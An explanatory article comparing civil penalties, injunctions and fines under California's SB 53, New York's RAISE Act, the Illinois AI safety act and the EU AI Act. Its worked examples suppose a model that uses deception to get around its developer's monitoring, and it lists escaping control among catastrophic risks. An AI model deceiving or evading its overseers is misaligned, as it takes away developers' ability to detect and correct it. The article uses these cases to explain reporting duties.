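# Civil penalties and injunctions in AI safety laws: US states and the EU AI Act compared

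## What are the tools for enforcing an AI safety law?

AI safety laws require the companies that build the most capable AI models to assess how dangerous those models are, disclose what they find and act on it. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one since September 2025. The European Union's AI Act dates from 2024 and covers far more than these models, but one chapter is about them. The state legislators were concerned about large dangers, such as a model that gives expert help with a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control. All four laws enforce their rules with a few legal tools, most of them much older than AI.

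A civil penalty is money that a court orders a violator to pay to the state. The state can get it without a criminal conviction and without showing that anyone suffered a loss. An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing something. A company that disobeys one is in contempt of court, and the judge can impose further sanctions until it complies. A corrective measure is a step that a regulator, rather than a court, requires of a company, such as fixing a model, restricting its use or taking it off the market.

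A civil penalty differs from both a criminal fine and damages. A criminal fine requires a prosecution, in which the state must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and it leaves the company with a conviction. In a civil case, the state normally has to show only that its account is more likely true than not. Damages compensate a victim in proportion to their loss, and the victim usually has to sue for them. The penalty sections of the three state acts are purely civil. New York and Illinois also rule out a private right of action, so a person harmed by a violation cannot sue under the act itself. That person may still have a claim under ordinary law, such as for negligence, because all three acts preserve existing remedies.

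### A missing incident report

Suppose a large developer discovers that one of its models has been using deception to get around the company's monitoring, outside any test meant to provoke it and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Each of the three state acts counts that as a critical safety incident, which the developer must report to a state agency by a deadline. Suppose also that the developer lets the deadline pass without reporting it.

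To obtain a civil penalty for an unreported incident, the state's attorney general must sue the developer and show that the incident met the law's definition and that the developer did not report it. The court then sets the amount according to how serious the violation was. The absence of injuries is not a defence. The penalty gives this developer and others a financial reason to report incidents, but paying it does not give the agency the missing report.

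If a developer fails to report an incident on time, a judge could issue an injunction ordering it to file the report within days and to set up a procedure so that staff report the next incident on time. Getting such an order for this violation is not straightforward for an attorney general, because the only injunction that California's act expressly provides for protects whistleblowers. To get any other injunction, the state has to use other laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI, for example, rests on the state's general statutes on unfair business practices and public nuisance.

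A corrective measure can apply to the model as well as the missing report. If the AI Act covered the company, the European Commission, the EU's executive, could demand documents and test the model. Under *Article 93* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, it could then require the company to meet a neglected duty, to reduce a serious risk revealed by the testing, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It would not need a judge's permission first.

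A prosecutor could not bring criminal charges under the state acts. Damages would not help either, because nobody in this example has lost anything yet, and reporting duties are meant for that situation.

### The four laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) came first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year are large frontier developers and have heavier duties. They must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document describing how they assess and manage catastrophic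 risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

Some of SB 53's duties also apply to smaller frontier developers. They must publish a transparency report with each new model, report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery, and make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Only the attorney general can sue for a civil penalty, and only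 a large frontier developer is liable for one. So a start-up below the revenue threshold that failed to report an incident would break the law but face no penalty under it. The New York and Illinois laws have the same gap.

New York replaced the text of its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, in March 2026, so older summaries are a poor guide to the current law. The bill that lawmakers sent to Governor Kathy Hochul in 2025 prohibited the deployment of frontier models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Hochul signed it in December 2025. The replacement drops that prohibition and is much closer to California's law, with almost identical definitions. The current version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on January 1, 2027, and applies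 only to models that developers build, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. Developers must report incidents to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, a shorter deadline than California's. Large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement naming their owners and contacts, renew it every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. The attorney general sues for most violations. The office can levy a smaller daily penalty, after notice and a hearing, on a developer that fails to file its disclosure statement or to correct false information in it.

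Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, here the Illinois Act, on July 6, 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), describes it as the third state law on "the same core regulatory template". Its 72-hour deadline and disclosure statement come from New York's law, and its whistleblower protections come from California's. It adds a requirement that each large frontier developer hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the act's framework and transparency rules. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and from that day no large frontier developer may operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The duties to publish a framework and to commission an audit begin a year later, on January 1, 2028. Incident reports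 go to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general, who alone can sue for the main penalties. As in New York, the agency itself can penalize a developer for a missing disclosure statement.

Unlike the state laws, the EU's AI Act regulates many kinds of AI products, from chatbots to medical devices. Its closest counterpart to the state laws is its rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. A company that offers such a model in the EU is its provider, wherever the company has its headquarters. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, a provider's basic duties are to prepare technical documentation, inform businesses that build on the model, have a copyright policy and summarize the training data. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classifies as models with systemic risk, must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the systemic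 risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. Most of the relevant providers have signed a code of practice that explains how to do this.

Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that several bodies enforce the AI Act. The Commission has exclusive jurisdiction over general-purpose models and acts through its AI Office. The Act applies in stages, and an amending package, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved several of the dates. The package entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, just in time to postpone the rules for high-risk systems such as those used in hiring. The first date below comes from FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, and the others from Wilson Sonsini and Help Net Security.

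| Date | What starts to apply under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | The original list of banned AI practices |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models newly placed on the market |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties |
| December 2, 2026 | Bans on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material |
| August 2, 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |
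| December 2, 2027 | Postponed rules for most high-risk AI systems |
| August 2, 2028 | Postponed rules for high-risk systems inside regulated products |

### Holding developers to their own plans

None of the three state acts requires a model to pass a safety test before release. SB 53 succeeded SB 1047, a California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, SB 1047 would have required developers to build in a full shutdown capability and put safety protocols in place before training began. SB 53 dropped both requirements. The law firm DLA Piper, in *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), interprets all three state laws as requiring transparency and reporting instead of imposing substantive restrictions on development and deployment.

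The choice shows in what the attorneys general can sue over. In all three states a large frontier developer is liable for a penalty if it:

- fails to publish or submit a required document;
- makes a prohibited misleading statement;
- fails to report an incident;
- fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework.

Illinois also counts failure to commission the audit as a violation. Nearly all of these violations concern paperwork. The exception is failure to follow the framework, which covers what the company does with its models, but the company writes that standard itself. A promise to "consider appropriate safeguards" is much harder to break than a promise to hold back any model above a stated danger threshold. The acts limit such vagueness somewhat by listing ten topics that every framework must address, and New York requires developers to describe them "in detail". But a developer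 may also rewrite its framework, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It can therefore lawfully weaken a commitment if it does so openly and doesn't violate the old version while that version is still in force.

The case for this design is that legislators don't yet know enough to write anything more specific. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, Ziosi (2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence. In this account, companies design the safety practices because they hold most of the expertise, and the government checks their claims. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Both arguments depend heavily on the government checking companies' claims. California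 learns of a broken promise mainly from the developer's filings, whistleblowers or the news. Illinois will have auditors with access to unredacted documents, but not before 2028.

As written, the EU AI Act requires more of companies than California's SB 53 does. It requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk, whatever they have promised. The Commission can therefore object that a company's safety plan is inadequate even when the company is following it. California's attorney general would struggle to make that argument under SB 53 alone.

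### Who decides

An American attorney general has to sue a developer to enforce an AI safety law. The office gathers evidence and files a complaint, and the developer can contest the facts and the reading of the statute before a judge. The developer owes no penalty until the court rules or the two sides settle, and it doesn't have to change its conduct before then unless the judge grants a temporary order. The agency that receives incident reports is often not the one that can sue. California's Office of Emergency Services collects them but cannot penalize anyone under SB 53. The New York office that receives them must consider passing them to the attorney general. Only Illinois has developers send them to the attorney general directly.

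In the EU, the European Commission investigates, decides and imposes the fine itself. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on August 10, 2026, sets out the steps. The Commission can demand access to a model for testing, including every level of access that the provider's own employees have, and more if the evaluation requires it. If it suspects an infringement, it opens proceedings, sends the provider its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a written reply before it decides. The provider can see the documents behind the findings, with business secrets removed, and its outside lawyers and experts can normally see the full versions. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before proceedings begin, based on an initial finding that the provider has broken the rules.

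A court reviews a fine only after it has been imposed, and only if the company challenges it. *Article 101* of the EU AI Act gives the Court of Justice of the European Union unlimited jurisdiction over the fine. The Court can cancel, reduce or increase it, so an appeal carries some risk.

This arrangement should be faster than a lawsuit, and it gives the first decision to people who have tested the model, but it also means that the body making the accusation is the first to rule on it. Its speed in practice will depend on how readily the European Commission uses its formal powers, and the Commission's guidance on the August 2026 changes suggests it will be patient. The guidance describes technical compliance dialogues, which are working discussions between the AI Office and a provider, as "a first tool of choice", with the formal powers available if discussion is not enough. These dialogues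 can fix a problem without a formal decision, but they give outsiders less information than an attorney general's complaint, which sets out the alleged violations in a court file.

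## What can California, New York and Illinois fine a developer for, and how much?

A court can fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million for a single violation of California's SB 53. New York and Illinois have the same maximum for a first violation and allow up to $3 million for each later one. As of early December 2026, only California's penalties are in force.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
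|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum for each later violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Penalty for skipping an annual audit | No audit duty | No audit duty | Yes, up to the maximums above |
| Daily penalty for a missing or false disclosure statement | None | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Who sues for the main penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
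| Start of penalties | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 (framework and audit duties from 2028) |

### California's four violations

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) penalizes developers for failing to provide required documents, making misleading statements, failing to report incidents, or violating their own frameworks.

The documents are the framework, any materially changed framework with the reason for the change, a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model, and a regular summary for the Office of Emergency Services of the catastrophic risks from the developer's internal use of its models. Because the clause requires a "compliant" document, publishing a deficient one is also a violation. For example, a framework that left out one of the ten mandatory topics, such as how the company protects unreleased models from theft,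 would not comply. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for California legislators, describes the bill as setting no particular standards for these disclosures and only requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risk. A thin document may therefore comply, even if the company admits in it to doing very little.

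The ban on misleading statements covers what a developer says about catastrophic risk from its models and about how it manages that risk. For large developers, it also covers what they say about whether they follow their frameworks. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

For incidents, the penalty clause refers to the act's whole reporting section, so a developer should be liable for missing either the 15-day deadline or the 24-hour deadline for imminent dangers. Its lawyers could point out that the 24-hour rule uses "disclose" while the penalty clause uses "report", but it would be odd for the more urgent duty to carry no penalty.

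A company's failure to follow its framework is the hardest violation for outsiders to detect. Suppose a company promises in its framework to get independent testing for biological-weapons risk before every release, then releases a model after running only its own tests. The attorney general would have to show what the framework required on the release date and prove, mostly from internal records, what the company did.

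The penalty depends on "the severity of the violation", up to a maximum of $1 million. SB 53 doesn't set a minimum or list what makes a violation severe. The maximum doesn't vary with revenue, so it is the same for a developer with $600 million a year as for one with $50 billion. A judge could reasonably order a token sum for a report that arrived two days late and the maximum for a deliberate cover-up. Only the attorney general can sue under SB 53, not the district attorneys and city attorneys who enforce many of California's other business laws.

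A developer may eventually be able to comply with California's incident rules by following a federal reporting standard instead. The state's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal standard that is at least as strict as California's. A developer that declares it will follow that standard would then violate SB 53 by breaking it. New York and Illinois have similar provisions. The Illinois provision is the broadest because following the federal standard can replace compliance with the whole act, but the standard must also require independent audits.

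### What New York and Illinois add

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the RAISE Act, lists almost word for word the same violations as California's law. The main difference is that New York sets a higher maximum for repeat violations. New York also expressly preserves a developer's right to argue that another person or factor was responsible for any harm. That argument shouldn't defeat a penalty for a missing document, because that penalty doesn't require harm, but it could reduce the amount by making the violation look less severe.

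New York may also require more documents in future. Under the act, the new office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules and may consider further reporting requirements, such as information after an incident or copies of frameworks. A large developer that ignored such a rule would arguably have failed to send a document required under the act, a violation with a penalty of up to $1 million. California's legislators, by contrast, removed a power for the attorney general to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

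Unlike the other penalties, the daily penalty for a missing or false disclosure statement is fixed at $1,000 regardless of severity, and New York's office can impose it without going to court. A full year without a statement would cost a developer $365,000. If the developer hasn't paid its share of the office's costs, the office can also levy the amount owed.

These sums come on top of any other penalty under the act. An attorney general could therefore argue that a missing disclosure statement is also a failure to send a required document, which could carry a separate $1 million penalty. The act refers here to a "large frontier model", a term it never defines. It probably means a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer, because only those companies have to file.

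The Illinois General Assembly copied the daily penalty, including the undefined term, but requires developers to renew the statement every year instead of every two. Penalties go into a fund connected to the attorney general's office.

In Illinois, the violations become punishable in stages. From January 1, 2027, the attorney general can seek penalties over transparency reports, incident reports, summaries of internal risk and misleading statements. The duty to have a framework and comply with it starts in 2028, so a developer would have the better argument against a penalty for breaking its framework in 2027. The attorney general could still try to seek one, because the penalty clause has no such delay and the act defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, which large developers should already have because of California's law.

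None of the three acts reduces a penalty if another state has already collected one. From January 2027, a developer that operates in all three states and conceals one reportable incident could owe up to $1 million in each. The total could be higher if a court counts a long concealment as several violations.

### Duties without a penalty

All three acts require large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and to keep unredacted versions of redacted documents for five years, but their penalty clauses do not cover skipping the review or destroying the originals. An attorney general could still penalize a developer for skipping the review if its framework promised one.

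California and Illinois also require developers to tell safety staff about their rights as whistleblowers. Large developers there must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. No penalty clause mentions these duties or retaliation, so employees are left to enforce the ban on retaliation themselves.

The largest omission is smaller frontier developers, which have duties under all three acts but face no penalties. A subsidiary of a large corporate group can't use this gap, because the $500 million revenue test counts affiliates. But the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a start-up that first passes the threshold in 2027 would be liable for penalties only for what it does from 2028, even if it already had one of the world's most capable models.

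The California Legislature treated smaller companies more gently because, according to its findings, it wanted to track the most advanced models "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also conceded that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that the state may then need more legislation. This is a sensible reason to ask less of a small company, but a weaker one for requiring it to report dangerous incidents without penalizing it for failing to. Because SB 53 leaves existing remedies intact, California's attorney general might still reach a smaller developer through the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), a general statute against unlawful business practices with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

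### Employees' right to sue

SB 53 lets some employees of frontier developers of any size bring their own lawsuits. These are employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not silence or punish them for reporting a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate, and they need only reasonable cause to believe that the violation or danger exists.

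Suppose a safety researcher tells the attorney general that the company skipped a promised test, and is fired a month later. In court, the researcher must show that the disclosure more likely than not contributed to the firing, even if it wasn't the main reason. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired the researcher anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. That is a much higher standard than civil defendants usually have to meet.

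The researcher can also ask for a temporary order before trial, for example to get the job back, by showing reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. The judge has to consider whether the dismissal would discourage other safety staff from speaking up. An appeal doesn't suspend the order. If the researcher wins, the court can make the company pay the researcher's legal fees. The section sets no amount for damages, but its remedies add to those available under other state laws.

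The whistleblower section of SB 53 uses somewhat wider definitions than the rest of the act. It covers dangers from any foundation model, meaning a general model trained on broad data, and not just from those above the computing threshold. The section does not protect contractors, whose removal the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists among the late concessions to the bill's opponents. Employees outside the safety teams have to rely on California's general whistleblower statute.

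The Illinois General Assembly adopted the same ban on retaliation without California's rules on proof, legal fees and temporary orders. Because the AI law bars private lawsuits, an Illinois employee would sue under the state's existing Whistleblower Act, which legislators amended to forbid retaliation against employees who in good faith disclose a violation of the AI law. The amendment protects all employees, including those with no safety role, and doesn't specify whom they have to tell.

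New York's act has no whistleblower section, so employees there depend on the state's general labor law and have the least specific protection of the three states. This matters for penalties as well as fairness, because insiders are most likely to notice when a developer breaks its framework, which is a violation in all three states.

### What the Illinois audit adds

An attorney general who suspects that a developer has broken its framework normally starts with the company's public documents. In Illinois, from 2028, there will also be a report by an independent auditor with access to everything reasonably necessary for the work. The report, which the lead auditor must sign, has to state whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's framework and transparency rules, describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls in detail.

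An unfavorable audit report does not itself trigger a penalty. But if the auditor finds that the developer materially deviated from its framework, investigators have something close to a description of a violation, written by an expert who has seen the internal records. Even a favorable report would help an investigator, since it must describe the audit's methods and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed.

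Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer may black out trade secrets and material that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The attorney general can request access to the report, but those redactions still apply. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have given that state's attorney general the unredacted audit report on request.

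An attorney general who sues may still be able to obtain the redacted passages by asking for the unredacted copy as evidence. The developer has to keep that copy for as long as the model is deployed and for five years afterwards. The legislators seem to have expected the state to obtain such documents, since they exempted unredacted reports and auditors' working papers from public records requests.

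The audit also has weaknesses as a source of evidence. It doesn't cover the act's separate section on incident reporting, although an auditor checking the framework would examine the company's procedures for identifying and responding to incidents. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, can require the auditor to work on its premises, and can restrict note-taking. The act bars each from having a financial interest in the other and bans payment that depends on the result, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general seek penalties from auditors who intentionally or recklessly broke its audit rules, but the Illinois act has no equivalent provision.

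### From a share of training costs to $1 million

For a first violation, the main civil penalty in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) would have been up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. For a later violation, it would have been up to 30%. The bill based that cost on average cloud computing prices at the time of training, whatever the developer actually paid. It covered a newly trained model only if this cost exceeded $100 million, so the maximum penalty for such a model would have been more than $10 million for a first violation and more than $30 million for a later one.

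SB 1047's penalty was much harder to trigger than SB 53's because it was available only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. An earlier version, in LegiScan's *Bill Text*, had the same percentages without that condition. Morgan Lewis' *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024) attributes the change to input from the technology community, which wanted to keep such laws from stifling innovation. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* reports that Anthropic was behind many of the final amendments.

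Comparing only the maximum penalties makes California's retreat from SB 1047 to SB 53 look simpler than it was. Suppose a developer discovers its model deceiving its monitors and fails to report it, but no harm follows. Under SB 1047, the attorney general would have had to show an imminent threat to the public to get any penalty based on training costs. Under SB 53, the failure to report is enough for a penalty, but the state can collect at most $1 million. SB 1047 would also have let the attorney general seek damages, punitive damages and legal fees, none of which are in SB 53's penalty clause.

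In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) explained that he rejected the bill because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security, and because it applied strict standards without considering whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He did not object to the penalty amounts or mention the penalty formula, and he wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable".

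Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53. For SB 53, he followed the advice of an expert group that Newsom had convened after vetoing SB 1047. In a press release, Wiener's office described the new bill as balancing AI's risks with its benefits and cited the group's "trust, but verify" approach. In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection still described the bill's penalty as "an unspecified civil penalty". A later version set the maximum at $10 million, and by early September it was $1 million.

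The committee's September analysis gives "to address opposition concerns" as the reason for the cut. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, both industry groups, opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless legislators amended it. Anthropic supported it. In remarks that CalMatters transcribed, Wiener listed the $1 million penalty alongside other changes, such as simpler safety disclosures and lighter duties for smaller companies.

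Some of the other concessions may matter as much as the lower maximum penalty. Legislators raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, so the penalties no longer apply to companies between those figures. They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030. They also narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to those that cause harm, so there are fewer incidents that a developer can be penalized for concealing.

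New York's maximums fell by the same proportion a few months later. The bill its legislature passed in 2025 allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. SB 1047's percentages would give the same amounts for a model costing $100 million. The New York Law Journal (2025) reports that Governor Hochul "pressed substantially downward" on the penalties during negotiations, and calls the resulting stakes modest. New York governors often sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will soon amend it. The National Law Review lists lower penalties among the changes lawmakers promised in this case, and the legislature made that change in the March 2026 rewrite.

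New York most likely lowered its penalties to match California's. The same rewrite replaced New York's computing-cost test for large developers with SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, and Morrison Foerster describes the lower penalties as bringing the law closer to California's. But New York kept a threefold increase for repeat violations, so the match is incomplete.

Illinois adopted New York's figures and restored the independent audit that California had dropped. The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic still backed the bill, that the Illinois House passed it unanimously and that only five senators voted against it.

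## How does the EU AI Act set its fines?

The AI Act caps each fine at a fixed sum or a percentage of the company's worldwide annual revenue (called "turnover" in EU law), usually whichever is higher. The maximum therefore rises with the size of the company, while the American maximums are the same for every large developer. Article 99 covers AI systems, such as hiring tools and chatbots, and the companies that make, sell or use them. Article 101 covers the providers of general-purpose AI models, on which many of those systems run.

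| Breach | Who decides on the fine | Maximum fine | Turnover above which the percentage sets the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited AI practices (Article 99) | National authorities or the AI Office | €35 million or 7% | €500 million |
| Most other breaches involving AI systems (Article 99) | National authorities or the AI Office | €15 million or 3% | €500 million |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to authorities (Article 99) | National authorities or the AI Office | €7.5 million or 1% | €750 million |
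| Breaches by providers of general-purpose models (Article 101) | European Commission | €15 million or 3% | €500 million |

### Fines for AI systems

Each EU country writes its own penalty rules within the limits of Article 99. The amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* lets countries use warnings and non-monetary measures as well as fines. In most countries a regulator can impose the fine, but a country can have its courts do so if its legal system requires it. Each country also decides to what extent it fines its own public bodies.

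The highest maximum fine is for practices that the Act bans, such as offering a system designed to make sexual images of real people without their consent. The middle one is for breaching most duties concerning high-risk systems, or transparency duties such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. The lowest is for giving a regulator, or an organization that certifies high-risk products, bad information in reply to a request.

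Article 99 lists ten considerations for deciding whether to fine a company and how much. An authority must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and how many people it affected, as well as the company's size, its market share and any money it made or saved by breaking the rules. A company can influence the decision by reporting the breach itself, cooperating with the authority and acting to limit the harm. The authority must also consider fines that other authorities have already imposed for the same conduct. California's SB 53 lists only one factor for a judge to consider, the severity of the violation.

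### Working out the maximum

The maximum fine for an ordinary breach is €15 million or 3% of the company's turnover, whichever is higher. The two are equal at a turnover of €500 million, so the fixed sum sets the maximum below that level and the percentage sets it above. A company with €200 million in turnover could owe up to €15 million, although 3% of its turnover is only €6 million. One with €2 billion could owe up to €60 million, and one with €50 billion up to €1.5 billion. An authority can also fine any of these companies less than €15 million, such as €50,000, or impose no fine.

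For small and medium-sized enterprises, Article 99 caps the fine at the lower of the fixed amount and the percentage of turnover, rather than the higher. A start-up with €20 million in turnover that sells a banned system can be fined at most €1.4 million, which is 7 percent of its turnover, instead of €35 million.

The Digital Omnibus extended part of this protection to small mid-caps, companies that have recently outgrown the definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise. They get the lower figure for ordinary breaches and misleading answers, but not for prohibited practices. For a small mid-cap with €100 million in turnover, the maximum fine for an ordinary breach fell from €15 million to €3 million. If the same company sells a banned system, it can still be fined €35 million, more than a third of its annual turnover.

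The percentage applies to turnover in "the preceding financial year". EU competition law uses similar wording to mean the year before the decision, not the year before the breach. If the courts read the AI Act the same way, the maximum fine for a fast-growing developer will rise while its case goes on. A company that had €5 billion in turnover when it broke the rules, and €20 billion in the year before the decision, would face a maximum of €600 million instead of €150 million.

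### Fines for model providers

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models for four kinds of conduct:

- infringing the Act's rules for such providers;
- ignoring a request for information or documents, or answering it incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly;
- refusing to give the Commission access to a model for testing;
- failing to carry out a corrective measure, such as restricting the model.

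All four breaches in Article 101 have the same maximum fine, 3% of turnover or €15 million. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for withholding information or access, but this does not appear in the European Commission's text of the article. The Commission depends on the provider for most of its evidence, so if the maximum for withholding it were lower, a provider with something serious to hide might find it cheaper to withhold the evidence and pay the smaller fine. Article 99 does have this weakness, because its maximum is 1% for a misleading answer about an AI system but 3% for most of the breaches that answer might conceal.

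The Commission also has to find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Article 99 lists intent and negligence only as factors to consider, which suggests that a national authority could fine a company that was not at fault. Courts may reject that reading, because the EU's data protection law also mentions fault only as a factor, yet the Court of Justice ruled in 2023, in a case about the German property company Deutsche Wohnen, that authorities can fine only intentional or negligent breaches of that law.

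Negligence is not hard to prove under that ruling. A company is negligent if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was unlawful, even if it did not know which rule it was breaking. The big model providers have had official guidelines since July 2025, and many have discussed their duties directly with the AI Office, so few could plausibly claim ignorance. A provider would do better to argue that the duty itself was unclear, for instance that nobody could have known how much testing counts as adequate for a new kind of risk.

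Article 99 caps fines for small firms at a fixed amount or a percentage of turnover, whichever is lower. Article 101, which covers providers of general-purpose models, applies the higher cap even to small firms. A start-up with €20 million in turnover that provides such a model could owe up to €15 million, three quarters of its annual revenue. If Article 101 used the lower cap, the maximum would be 3% of turnover, or €600,000. The start-up's main protection is the requirement that fines be proportionate, which should rule out anything close to the maximum for a minor breach. California, New York and Illinois exempted smaller developers from penalties altogether.

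For the largest companies, the maximum fine may depend on whose turnover counts. Christoph estimates that 3% of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Article 99 refers to the turnover of an "undertaking", a term that in competition law can cover a whole corporate group, but Article 101 refers only to the turnover of providers. A developer that belongs to a larger group could therefore argue that only its own revenue counts. The Commission would probably reply that a group shouldn't be able to reduce its fines by putting its AI work in a subsidiary.

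The Commission has more freedom than national authorities in setting the amount of a fine. It must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, keep the fine proportionate and take account of certain commitments by the provider. Article 101 doesn't mention self-reporting, cooperation or money gained from the breach. The Commission can still consider them when judging the infringement's gravity, but providers have no written assurance that reporting themselves will help.

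### A case against a model provider, step by step

If the AI Office suspected that a provider had released a model with systemic risk without properly testing whether it could help with cyberattacks, it would probably raise the matter in an informal dialogue first, then formally request documents. It can also test the model, and it can take all these steps before the Commission opens proceedings. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests to providers on August 24, 2026.

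The case can end at this stage without a fine. If the provider offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to competition law, where companies often settle an investigation by promising to change their behavior.

If the Commission does want to impose a fine, it has to follow the procedure in the European Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026:

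1. **Opening.** The Commission opens proceedings on its own initiative or after a complaint from a company that builds products on the model.
2. **Preliminary findings.** The Commission sends the provider its objections. Only then can the provider ask to see the file.
3. **Reply.** The provider can ask for more than the minimum 21 days. Its written answer may not exceed 50 pages, not counting annexes of evidence, and the Commission can ignore anything that arrives late.
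4. **Decision.** The Commission fines the provider or closes the case.
5. **Review.** The provider can take the decision to the EU's Court of Justice.

The regulation doesn't provide for an oral hearing, so companies exercise their right to be heard in writing. The page limit is fairly generous, since 50 single-spaced pages can hold nearly 40,000 words. Access to the evidence may be a bigger problem, because the outside lawyers and technical experts who see the unredacted file aren't allowed to share what they learn with their client. The engineers who built the model therefore can't see all the evidence about it, and the outside experts have to assess that evidence without discussing the confidential parts with them.

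The Commission can reopen a closed case if the provider breaks a binding commitment, if the earlier decision relied on misleading information, or if the systemic risks from the model change significantly. The last condition could easily be met if the provider keeps updating the model.

Neither Article 101 nor the regulation sets a deadline for the decision, so the only time limit is the limitation period. The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine, counted from the conduct or, if the conduct continues, from when it stops. A request for information, a request to test the model, an invitation to a structured dialogue or the opening of proceedings restarts the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years.

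If a provider's breach ended on March 1, 2027, the Commission would have until March 1, 2032 to fine it. A request for information in June 2030 would extend that deadline to June 2035. Further requests could extend it again, but not beyond March 1, 2037, not counting any time the case spends in court. Once a fine is final, the Commission has five years to collect it, and steps to enforce payment restart that period.

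A provider that challenges a fine goes first to the General Court, the lower of the two courts that make up the Court of Justice of the European Union. All the Commission's decisions under the Act are open to review, according to Mishcon's *Recital 169*, a copy of that part of the Act's preamble. Judges can change the amount of a fine, but they can normally only annul other unlawful decisions and leave the Commission to decide again. The provider must still pay the fine while the case is pending, unless the Court grants a suspension or the Commission agrees to another arrangement.

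### What signing the code of practice is worth

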